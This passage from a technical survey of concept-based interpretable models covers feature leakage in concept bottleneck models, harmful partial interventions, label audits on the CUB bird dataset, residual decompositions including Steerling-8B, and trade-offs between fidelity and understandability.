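where C is the feature's true value, Ĉ is the model's version of it, and Y is the label. In the finch example, the right side is 0 because C never varies, and the left side is one bit because Ĉ reveals which of two equally common species the bird is. Features can also leak information about each other. This happens when the model's version of feature i says more about feature j than the true value of i does.

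This definition doesn't distinguish a misleading feature from one that is more precise than its label. If redpolls have redder crowns than house finches, scores of 0.9 and 0.8 could accurately measure redness, but they would still count as leakage because the yes-or-no labels leave out the difference.

The debate began with two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a prediction, to examine how models recognise features. In some examples, the maps for wing pattern or leg colour covered the whole bird. A model can therefore predict a feature accurately without relying only on the relevant part of the picture. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that when features are probabilities or logits instead of yes-or-no values, the head can get information from them about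 other features or the label.

### The case against leakage

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, attributes leakage to the training objective. The feature loss requires each feature value to contain enough information to recover its label, but allows the value to contain other information too. In the worst case, a single value could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the objective.

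Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a third loss. Its aim is

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0

where Zⱼ is the value that the head receives for feature j. The condition means that once we know whether the feature is present, its value tells us nothing more about the photograph. For a yes-or-no feature, the loss is proportional to the squared distance between Zⱼ and a fixed target, which is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". A setting γ controls its strength.

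In the finch example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to logits of about 2.2 and 1.4. The new loss pulls both towards 3. The model also adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value, so the head can't rely on small differences. Interventions become simpler too, because "present" now has a definite value.

Almudévar and colleagues tested this by leaving some image properties out of the list of named features. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about a missing property the feature values removed, beyond what the true features revealed. MPI3D and Shapes3D show simple objects labelled by shape, CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes, and AwA2 has photographs of animals. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with the minimal one at its strongest setting, in per cent.

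| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The results for the simple objects strongly support the diagnosis. The named features contain little information about an object's shape, yet the ordinary model identifies it almost perfectly, so most of its accuracy must come from information that the names don't cover. Some of the leaked information had no bearing on the label. In Shapes3D, for example, the ordinary model's features removed 20.6 per cent of the uncertainty about orientation.

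The remedy works less well on photographs. It hardly reduced leakage on CIFAR-10 and removed only about a third of it on CUB. The measure covers only the properties that the researchers left out and had labels for, so other information could still get through. But the model predicted the named features almost as well as before, with accuracy on CUB falling from 96.3 to 95.8 per cent.

Correcting several features sometimes increased the ordinary model's error. With weak and medium settings of γ, the minimal model responded best to corrections, particularly when some features remained uncorrected. On AwA2, all the models leaked little information and responded almost identically to corrections. Almudévar and colleagues don't consider the minimal model's lower accuracy a drawback, because it shows that the model's predictions depend less on information outside the named features.

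### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but rejects the goal of eliminating it. If the named features don't determine the label, a model without leakage can't be accurate, and he considers such incomplete feature sets normal. He cites user studies in which people preferred accuracy to interpretability. He also argues that no one can test whether leakage makes a model "uninterpretable" until someone specifies how to measure interpretability.

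He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The model's version of each feature must split into a part that follows the name and a residual part R that holds everything else. Sufficiency then requires

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

so that the residual parts contain everything the photograph reveals about the label beyond the named features. Localisation requires that what a feature reveals about the label sits in the part that an intervention changes. If a user corrects "red crown" but the network has stored a copy of the same information elsewhere, the head can go on using the copy.

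To encourage this, he adds the following loss to the usual two:

L_int = E[Ly(f(g(x | C := c)), y)]

The notation g(x | C := c) means that all the named features have been set to their true values. The loss therefore penalises mistakes that remain after a user has corrected every feature. Independent training is the limiting case in which this loss outweighs the others. He proves that minimising L_int is equivalent to maximising sufficiency under certain assumptions, including that interventions leave the residual unchanged. He gives no such proof for localisation, but suggests it follows from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions, since using the corrected value directly is simpler than storing a second copy.

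His main experiment makes CUB's attribute set incomplete by keeping only 7 of its 28 attribute groups, which leaves 22 features. He compares an independently trained model with a hybrid model that also passes 500 unnamed values to its linear head.

| Measure | Independent | Hybrid, trained with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average AUC for the named features | 93.9% | 93.7% |

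The hybrid model also responded well to corrections. Without L_int, hybrid models of this size became almost unresponsive, as did several other leaky designs. The same designs responded when trained with all 112 features, so the problem came from leakage combined with an incomplete feature list.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the models' five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.31 of its top five with the independent model. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, and a hybrid model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model. He concludes that if the independent model counts as interpretable, the hybrid model should too.

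The overlap is good evidence that the hybrid model uses the named features in a similar way, but it doesn't show how much of each score comes from them, because five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid model is also nearly 26 percentage points more accurate, and the 22 named features can't explain that difference. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that a model without leakage would explain no more and make many more mistakes.

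In another experiment, he applied L_int to an ordinary network without any feature loss. During training, he repeatedly set 22 hidden units to the true feature values. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the units came to track the features with an average AUC of 80.8 per cent, although nothing had directly trained them to do so.

A model can keep benign leakage through a correction only if it stores that information where the correction won't overwrite it. If each feature is a single number, setting it to 1 erases any other information it carried. In an experiment with only 9 of the 85 animal attributes in AwA2, jointly trained models of this type were more accurate than independently trained ones before any corrections, but their accuracy dropped as corrections began.

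Much of the dispute is therefore about values. Both sides expect a model to lose accuracy when it can use only an incomplete list of features, but they disagree about whether that loss is worth accepting. They also disagree about the factual question of whether leakage has to interfere with interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments show that it doesn't have to when the user corrects features in the way the training anticipated. Almudévar and colleagues observed the increase in error in models trained without L_int, so the two findings are compatible.

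### Corrections that make predictions worse

People rarely correct every feature. Suppose the redpoll classifier has a weight of 3 on "red crown", a weight of −4 on "thick beak" and a constant of −0.5. Given a house finch, which has both features, it predicts only 0.4 for each.

| Correction | Red crown | Thick beak | Logit | Probability of "redpoll" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
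| Crown only | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The classifier starts with the right answer, "not a redpoll", because its errors on the crown and the beak cancel out. Correcting the crown makes the answer wrong, and then correcting the beak makes it right again. L_int checks only the last row, so training with it alone would not penalise the mistake in the middle row.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied this problem in hybrid models. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors. They define the harm of correcting a set of features S as

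η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(S) is the average label loss after the correction and R(∅) is the average loss without any. They prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired. The reason is that the two conditions restrict what information the features and the residual contain, but not how the head responds to new combinations of them. A correction changes the feature and leaves the residual as it was, which can produce a combination that never occurred in training.

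Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that benign leakage can't guarantee useful interventions, because interventions also depend on the head, so this is less of a reversal than it may seem. The theorem formalizes this, and the experiments test whether L_int makes interventions useful.

On CUB, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 features and trained three hybrid models on each set. They then corrected the features one at a time in 512 random orders. L_int reduced the average harm after all 50 corrections from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting every feature now helped slightly. However, in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the loss was still higher at some point than with no corrections.

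To address this, they propose another loss:

L_mono = E[max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)]

The average is over photographs and randomly chosen steps. The loss adjusts only the head and the unnamed values, so the model can't reduce it by changing its predictions of the named features. Adding L_mono to L_int lowered the share of harmful orders to 51.4 per cent. The average peak harm along an order fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed close to 78 per cent in all three versions.

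These percentages include any increase in average loss, however small, so 91.2 per cent doesn't mean that most corrections produce wrong answers. Some of the "true" values may also be wrong, because each of CUB's labels for individual photographs comes from a single annotator. The experiment used random orders, whereas a real user would probably start with the features that look most wrong.

Verghese and colleagues also ran simulations with five named features and between two and fifteen unnamed ones, so they could check every order of correction. Without either new loss, 84 per cent of the orders were harmful. When the label depended more on the unnamed features, more orders were harmful and correcting everything did more harm, but the peak harm of partial corrections didn't change noticeably.

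The results weaken the claim that L_int is enough to make leakage harmless in practice. They don't show that removing leakage would solve the problem, because all the models tested were hybrids. The house finch example has no leakage, and correcting the crown still does harm.

### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

Many of these experiments use CUB, but most studies don't use its original feature labels. Koh and colleagues reduced the 312 attributes to 112 and set their values by majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same feature values. A photograph that shows a bird only from the front is still labeled with the tail pattern typical of its species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, by Saralajew and colleagues, examines how this affects the results.

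The species labels match the annotators' marks for individual photographs on only about 82 per cent of photograph-feature pairs, so a model that reproduced the annotators' marks exactly would score about 82 per cent on the species labels. The jointly trained concept bottleneck model in the audit scored 94.8 per cent. A model can score 100 per cent without detecting any of the features, by identifying the species and outputting that species' labels. Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, so a model that detected the features in each photograph might score above 82 per cent, but high accuracy on these labels is weak evidence that a model detects the features.

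Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the species from the annotators' marks alone. The best reached 37.5 per cent accuracy, while concept bottleneck models commonly exceed 70 per cent. The researchers treat this figure as a rough reference point, not a ceiling, because the marks are noisy and a network can detect shades of redness that a yes-or-no mark leaves out.

They then trained a new linear model to predict the species from each model's visible feature scores, to test how much of the original model's accuracy those scores could account for. The table gives accuracy in per cent. A concept embedding model represents each feature as a list of numbers.

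| Model | Feature labels used in training | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from its feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Per species | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2 | 57.2 |
| Concept embedding | Per species | 76.9 | 69.7 |
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 |

The concept embedding model's answers partly depend on information that its scores don't show. The ordinary model's scores account for nearly all of its accuracy, so any leaked information must be in the scores. Rounding them to yes or no does little to remove it when labels are assigned per species, because a complete list of yes-or-no features can identify a species just as well as a list of probabilities. The rounded scores still give 68.5 per cent accuracy.

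Saralajew and colleagues studied how this information enters the scores by training networks on the species labels and varying how much of the photograph could affect each local feature. The last row adds joint training on the bird's species.

| Part of the photograph seen | Training | Feature accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide area (ResNet-50) | Features only | 95.8 | 72.1 |
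| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | Features only | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | Features only | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | Features only | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | Joint | 70.6 | 55.0 |

Restricting the network's view to 33-pixel patches lowers species accuracy to near the 37.5 per cent reference point. Joint training then raises species accuracy by 12 percentage points while feature accuracy falls by 20, as we would expect if training on the species label shifts the feature predictions away from their named meanings and towards whatever helps predict species. The effect of patch size is harder to interpret, because changing the network may alter more than its field of view, and small patches also make it harder to recognise legitimate features such as wing shape.

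Even local features can rely on the wrong evidence. When the network was trained on species labels, the patch that activated a feature most strongly was near the right part of the bird in 80 per cent of cases for head features but only 18 per cent for body features. The network often used the head to predict features of the body, wings and tail, because the head is a good clue to the species. With training on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59 per cent for head features and 46 per cent for body features. The figures for tail and leg features remained low, at 8 and 4 per cent.

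In a final test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a feature describes. In the concept embedding model, blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases but lowered the feature's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who looked only at the scores would be unlikely to see why the prediction changed.

The audit doesn't settle whether leakage on CUB is benign, and it accepts Espinosa Zarlenga's point that some leakage can be. But Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiments use the species labels, so their high AUC for named features doesn't show that the models use the right parts of the bird. A birdwatcher who intervenes by correcting "curved beak" after looking at the beak may therefore be changing a score that the head uses as general evidence of the species. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test interventions, so how often such corrections lead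 to wrong predictions is unknown.

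## Adding a remainder for what the named features miss

If the named features don't determine a classifier's output, we can add a term for whatever they miss:

f(x) = Wφ(x) + r(x)

The remainder r(x) has one number per class, and W here includes the constants. The formula can match any classifier, whatever the features and weights, because we can always define r(x) as f(x) − Wφ(x). If all the weights are 0, the formula is still exact, but r is the whole classifier. How much the formula explains therefore depends on how large r is and how it changes when the features change.

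### How a remainder can cancel a contribution

The toy redpoll score from earlier, 2 × crown × (1 − feet), has 0.5 + crown − feet as its best linear fit. The remainder makes up the difference:

| Red crown | Webbed feet | Named part | Remainder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A red crown adds 1 point to the named part for every bird, but its effect on the score depends on whether the bird has webbed feet. If the bird doesn't have them, the remainder also rises by 1, so the score rises by 2. If it does, the remainder falls by 1, so the score doesn't change.

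This remainder is uncorrelated with both features, which rules out cancellation on average but not for a particular kind of bird. A limit on the size of r gives a firmer guarantee. If r always lies between −B and B, it can change by at most 2B between two inputs, so any effect calculated from Wφ alone is wrong by at most 2B. In the table, B is 0.5, and the crown's effect is wrong by 1, the maximum, in both cases.

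The effect of removing the crown also depends on how we remove it. If we set its value to 0 inside the model and hold r fixed, the score falls by exactly 1, as the crown's contribution predicts. If we instead paint the crown brown in the photograph, r can change too, so the score may change by a different amount.

### Fitting the labelled features first

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, explain existing image networks with a formula of this kind. They fit it in two steps:

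1. Fit a sparse linear model that predicts the network's answer from attributes people have marked in the photographs, such as "sky" or "bed".
2. Keep those weights and add a second linear model over the network's own hidden features, fitted so that the sum of the two predicts the network's answer.

They fit the attribute model first because, if they fitted both models together, the second could copy the network's last layer and the attributes would get no weight. They also limit the second model to a few directions in the hidden layer.

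The table shows how often each explanation gave the same answer as the network.

| Network | Attributes alone | With unlabelled directions |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes, indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | Not needed |
| Scenes, 16 categories | 46.2% | Over 75% with 8 directions |
| CUB birds, concept bottleneck model | 29.4% | Over 80% with 8 directions |
| CUB birds, ordinary ResNet-18 | 26.6% | Over 80% with 32 directions |

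For the scenes, even a linear model over all the hidden features matched only 97.7 per cent of the network's indoor-or-outdoor answers and 78.0 per cent of its 16-category answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits because they fitted the explanations to a different set of photographs from the one used to train the network.

Six attributes, including sky, floor and tree, are nearly enough to tell indoor from outdoor scenes. With 16 categories, the attributes reproduced 99.0 per cent of the network's "home or hotel" answers but none of its answers for seven others.

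The bird results are more surprising, because the concept bottleneck model predicts through 112 named features, yet an explanation fitted to annotators' labels for such features reproduced less than a third of its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model's feature values carry extra information, which is the leakage described earlier. The small sample of about 3,500 photographs, or 17 per species, may also have contributed.

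The unlabelled directions can help identify concepts missing from the named attributes. In the scene network, the photographs with the highest values on one direction showed castle-like buildings, and those with the highest values on another showed bowling alleys. Labelling such concepts and adding them to the attributes would leave less for the remainder to explain.

However, the shares depend on the order of fitting. Fitting the attributes first gives them credit for everything they have in common with the hidden features. In the 16-category case, the hidden features alone can reach the upper limit of 78.0 per cent, so fitting the hidden features first would leave the attributes with almost nothing to add.

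A remainder with few directions isn't necessarily small. Sixteen class scores can depend linearly on at most 16 directions, so a remainder with eight has half the maximum. In a yes-or-no classifier, a single direction can determine the whole logit. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against treating a low-dimensional remainder as proof that the attributes are sufficient.

### Measuring reliance on a side channel

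Some classifiers have a remainder built in from the start. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) call the extra path from the input to the answer a side channel. They show that many existing designs consist of the same three functions. One predicts the named features, another predicts the side channel's values from the same input, and a third combines the two into an answer.

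In the simplest design, the side channel adds a number to each class score, as r does. In other designs, it is a list of unnamed values, or it selects which of several logic rules to apply to the named features. LICEM, the text model that computes its weights from concept embeddings, also belongs to this family.

Debot and Marra distinguish between a readable formula and readable inputs. Suppose a model's linear head takes the named features and one unnamed value, and training has put the whole answer into the unnamed value. The weights show how the model combines its inputs, but the only input that matters has no meaning to the reader.

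Their measure of this problem is the sidechannel independence score (SIS). They run the model normally, then again with the side channel set to a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. The score is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same answer:

SIS = P(answer with side channel = answer without it)

On a test set of 1,000 images, their formula for the margin of error gives about 4 percentage points either way, although they quote 2.

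A high SIS doesn't guarantee that the contributions are right. Suppose the toy classifier outputs "redpoll" whenever its score is above 1. Replacing the remainder with its average of 0 changes none of the four outputs, so the SIS is 100 per cent, even though the crown's contribution is wrong for every bird.

Debot and Marra also use the idea in training, by penalising the difference between the model's probabilities with and without the side channel. They tested this on photographs of celebrities, where the model predicts properties such as "young" from other facial attributes, and on pairs of handwritten digits, where it predicts their sum.

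Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even on the digit task, where the two digits determine the answer. The penalty reduced this reliance and made the models respond better to corrections of their features. For the celebrity photographs, the most accurate model with a linear head scored 84.94 per cent without the penalty and 84.75 per cent with it. Named features such as "gray hair" had much more of the total weight in the model trained with the penalty. Because that model was chosen for its accuracy, the small drop doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by removing the side channel entirely.

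For the digits, models with a linear head could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. Debot and Marra explain this with exclusive-or, which a linear head over two features can't compute. The side channel can supply "only the first is present" and "only the second is present", and the head can add them up. The side channel then provides combinations of the features that the head can't compute, but no new information about the input. A remainder can therefore make up for either insufficient features or non-linearity, the two causes of error described earlier.

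The digit result also depends on how the model gives its answer. It answers a separate yes-or-no question for each possible sum, and "is the sum 7?" isn't linear in the digits. The answer is yes for 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 but no for 3 + 3 and 4 + 4, although both pairs of sums use the same digits in total. Suppose the model instead gave each possible sum s the score

s × (first digit + second digit) − s²/2

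and chose the sum with the highest score. This is linear in the digits and always correct. For 3 and 4, the scores are 24 for a sum of 6, 24.5 for 7 and 24 for 8. So for this task, a different output would remove the conflict without any side channel.

### Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built a remainder into the architecture of Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The model fills in masked tokens within a block of text instead of always predicting the next token, but it still computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary.

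Just before the output matrix, the model splits its hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from named concepts. Each concept i has a learned direction Kᵢ and a strength kᵢ between 0 and 1, and k is the sum of all the kᵢKᵢ. The second part, u, has the same form but uses a much larger set of learned concepts without names. The last part, ε, is whatever remains. Since the output layer is linear, the logit of token y splits in the same way:

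logit of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the token's row in the output matrix. The contribution of named concept i is kᵢ × (Kᵢ·W_y).

The split is exact because ε is defined as h − k − u, so it would be exact even if all the directions were random. For the same reason, an intervention on a concept has to keep the old value of ε. Recalculating ε after the change would cancel the change.

### Where the named concepts come from

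The model has 33,732 named concepts. To create them, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. This gave about 33,600 topics, and they added labels for tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to AI alignment. They then trained another model to label the passages in the training text.

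In a test of the generated names, people saw the words most characteristic of a concept and rated how well different names fitted, on a scale from 1 to 5. The generated names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The test covered only 34 concepts, but it suggests that the generated names describe real groupings.

The labels on individual passages are less reliable. A language model rated how relevant the predicted concepts were to passages the labelling model hadn't seen in training. The average rating was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present.

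### Keeping the three parts apart

Besides the usual loss for predicting tokens, training uses three losses:

- The concept loss compares the named concepts with the labels. Since a label covers a whole passage, the loss uses the probability that the concept is active in at least one of the passage's masked tokens, which is 1 − Π(1 − kᵢ).
- The reconstruction loss subtracts the correctly labelled named part from h and trains u to match what is left. This pushes ε towards 0.
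- The independence loss penalises covariance between k and u, so that the unnamed concepts don't repeat the named ones.

Madsen and colleagues also drop the residual ε at random during training to discourage the model from relying on it. To limit leakage, they sometimes replace the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones. They acknowledge that without such measures, the residual could account for most of the prediction, so the split would still be exact but would explain very little.

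These measures keep ε small, but the reconstruction loss moves everything the named concepts miss into u. For a reader who needs named concepts, the remainder r therefore consists of both u and ε. The independence loss doesn't prevent this remainder from cancelling named contributions. In the toy example, the remainder has zero covariance with each feature, yet it cancels the crown's contribution for every web-footed bird.

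### How much the named concepts account for

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of each logit that comes from concepts as

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

For Steerling-8B, the average is 0.876, which leaves about 12 per cent for ε. The 0.876 combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much the named ones contribute.

The measure also ignores signs. If named concepts contribute 5 to a logit, unnamed concepts −4.5 and the remainder 0.2, the concepts' share is 98 per cent, although the unnamed concepts cancel nearly all of the named contribution. A better measure for a reader would compare the difference between two tokens' logits with the part of it that comes from named concepts, since only differences affect the prediction.

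The concept loss of 0.002 is also hard to interpret, because it is an average over 33,732 labels, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. Suppose a passage has about eight labels, roughly the number of predictions per passage in the test of the labelling model. A model that gave every concept the same probability, regardless of the text, would then have a loss of about 0.0023. That also rounds to 0.002, so the reported figure can't show how well Steerling-8B detects its concepts.

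In a more informative test, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well the tokens each named concept promotes most strongly match its name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. No training loss directly rewards this match, so the result is reasonable evidence that many of the concept directions have the meaning their names suggest. It doesn't measure how much those directions matter to a typical prediction.

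### Scaling and benchmarks

The developers' own results suggest that the concept module costs little performance. They trained smaller models with and without it, using both ordinary next-token prediction and the masked method, over three orders of magnitude of computing power. In each case the loss fell as a power of compute:

| Training method | Exponent without concepts | Exponent with concepts |
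|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Masked tokens | −0.053 | −0.072 |

A more negative exponent means the loss falls faster, but it doesn't show that concepts help large models. The concept module makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues say the module holds back the smallest models, which makes the curve look steeper. They conclude that the module adds a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

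Their fit to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is fairly close for such a long extrapolation, but the comparison only tests whether the loss of models with concepts is predictable. It doesn't measure how much the concepts raise the loss at that size.

On benchmarks, Steerling-8B reportedly comes within about 10 per cent of the average performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ in their training data and methods, so we can't attribute the gap to the concept module alone.

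The measures of interpretability also improved with scale. However, concepts contributed a smaller share of the logits in Steerling-8B than expected from the small models, at 0.876 instead of 0.915.

### Can changing concepts correct errors?

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether intervening on Steerling-8B's named concepts could correct its mistakes. They used 400 short descriptions of patients and messages from patients. Doctors had judged that 144 of these involved a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Without intervention, the model detected 51 of the 144 hazards.

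For each case, they picked the 20 concepts whose average strengths differed most between detected and missed hazards of that type, leaving the case itself out of the averages. They then set these concepts to various values and had the model answer again. The table shows results for the 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor. The model had missed 85 of these and detected 47.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
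|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high value seen in detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones, and at every setting lost at least as many correct detections as it gained. Setting them to 0 worked better than the other four fixed values tested, which is odd if these concepts help the model recognise hazards.

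These interventions clearly didn't work, but the reason is less clear. Twenty concepts may account for only a small part of the logits, or the relevant information may be in u and ε, which the interventions didn't target. Medicine also makes up only about 8 per cent of the named topics, so the vocabulary may lack suitable concepts. Basu and colleagues didn't measure how much of each answer came from the named part.

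The contributions exactly predict a change in one token's logit, but the test was on whole answers. Each new token affects the ones after it, so even a small change can lead to a different answer. Basu and colleagues also generated the original answers with random sampling, and none of the eight conditions was a rerun of the unchanged model, so some of the gains and losses could be due to chance.

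Correcting errors was also difficult without named concepts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, the most successful method computed a direction from the difference between detected and missed hazards and added it to the hidden state. It corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. That is a better balance, but Basu and colleagues tested the direction on the same cases they had used to compute it.

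### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues make a stronger claim than the one made for Steerling-8B. They hold that a model can match any classifier while keeping the symmetries that make it interpretable, and that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability therefore results from how models are designed. The Standard Interpretable Model allows a residual under two conditions: the residual must not affect the interpretable part (isolation), and the combined model must keep the interpretable properties (consistency).

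ELUDE achieves something like isolation because it fixes the weights on the attributes before fitting the remainder. Consistency concerns the kind of cancellation in the toy example. If the named part gives a red crown 1 point and the remainder subtracts 3, a red crown lowers the combined model's score by 2. A useful consistency condition would have to rule out such a reversal.

Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built from their theory match equivalent opaque models without sacrificing interpretability. The model described earlier, which predicted tokens from concepts alone, did far worse than an ordinary one, so the residual most likely explains why the new models match opaque ones.

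The claim is difficult to reconcile with their own premises if we count the residual as part of the model. One premise is that fixing the concepts fixes the output. For two inputs x and x′ with the same feature values, the named parts are equal, so

f(x) − f(x′) = r(x) − r(x′)

The premise therefore holds for the whole model only if the remainder r depends on the features alone. If the user can follow only linear formulas, r must also be linear in the features, and we could then merge it into W. Any other remainder breaks at least one premise. With a fixed list of features, no model whose full output satisfies all the premises can match every classifier.

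A weaker version of the claim still holds. The named part, Wφ, can keep its meaning and its simple formula while the whole model, f, loses no accuracy, which a plain bottleneck with incomplete features can't achieve. But only Wφ is interpretable, so there is still a trade-off. The less of f that Wφ accounts for, the less of the accurate model we can interpret.

Design explains some of the trade-off. In the digit task, where the named features determine the answer, a better choice of output removes the conflict. The named attributes in the celebrity photographs leave out information needed to determine the answer, and no choice of second step can recover it. To support the strong claim for language, a model with its residual switched off would have to match its opaque counterpart.

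## What understandability costs in fidelity

Whether design causes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is hard to settle, partly because researchers use the word "trade-off" for three different exchanges.

### Three trade-offs

Simplifying an explanation without changing the classifier can reduce the explanation's fidelity. For example, a list of five features is easier to read than a list of fifty but reproduces the classifier's outputs less closely. LIME's objective balances simplicity against fidelity by adding a penalty for complexity to a measure of infidelity.

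Replacing a classifier with one that a person can follow, such as a concept bottleneck model with a short linear head, can reduce accuracy. The head explains the new classifier exactly, but the new classifier may misclassify more inputs than the original did.

A linear head can also become simpler because its features become more complicated. In the earlier exclusive-or example, one complicated feature could replace 1,023 products. Fidelity and accuracy would stay the same, but the reader would have to understand a harder feature.

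The amount of accuracy an interpretable model loses is a poor guide to how closely it matches the original classifier's predictions. The phrase-based version of CLIP described earlier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on bird photographs, but its predictions differed from CLIP's on 16 per cent of them.

### Shortening an explanation by hand

Suppose a redpoll logit is a weighted sum of five independent features, each standardised to a variance of 1. The weights are 3 for the red crown, 2 for the pink breast and 1 for each of the other three. The variance of the logit is the sum of the squared weights, 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 16, and an explanation that keeps only some of the features accounts for their share of that total.

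| Features kept | Share of variance | Typical error in the logit | Same answer as the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/16 = 56% | 2.6 | 77% |
| 2 | 13/16 = 81% | 1.7 | 86% |
| 3 | 14/16 = 88% | 1.4 | 88% |
| 4 | 15/16 = 94% | 1 | 92% |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The typical error is the square root of the variance left out. The last column is also based on the assumptions that the features are normally distributed and that the constant is 0, so the classifier labels half of all birds "redpoll".

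Stopping at two features may be reasonable on average, since the second adds 25 percentage points of explained variance and each later one adds about 6, but it can leave large errors on individual birds. For a bird whose three omitted features are each two standard deviations above their mean, the two-feature explanation misses 6 points of the logit.

Shortening the explanation loses little fidelity here because the weights are unequal. If all five were equal, two features would account for only 40 per cent of the variance. With 2,048 equal weights, any five would account for about 0.2 per cent. This is why, in the bottleneck models described earlier, keeping five weights per class changed many of the dense heads' predictions but hardly any of the sparse head's.

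### What correlation changes

Real features are rarely independent. If the crown and the breast have a correlation of ρ and the other three features remain independent, the variance of the logit becomes 16 + 12ρ, because the two contributions tend to reinforce or cancel each other. The table shows how much of this variance each choice explains after we refit the weights.

| Correlation | Crown alone | Breast alone | Crown and breast |
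|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 56% | 86% |
| 0 | 56% | 25% | 81% |
| −0.5 | 40% | 2.5% | 70% |

When two features are positively correlated, each carries some of the other's information, so a short explanation loses less fidelity. The shares of variance they explain separately add up to more than 100 per cent, so we can no longer divide the variance between them.

When the crown and breast are negatively correlated, the breast alone explains 2.5 per cent, while each feature with a weight of 1 explains 10 per cent. A method that scored features one at a time would discard the breast, even though adding it to the crown raises the share explained from 40 to 70 per cent, more than adding any other feature would.

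Refitting also changes what the weights mean. At a correlation of 0.5, the best explanation with only the crown gives it a weight of 4, because a redder crown usually comes with a pinker breast. This weight explains 73 per cent of the variance in the outputs, compared with 68 per cent for the original weight of 3. Despite its better fit, the refitted explanation wrongly predicts the effect of changing the crown alone. If someone makes the crown redder by one standard deviation and leaves the breast unchanged, the logit rises by 3, not 4.

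### When interpretability costs accuracy

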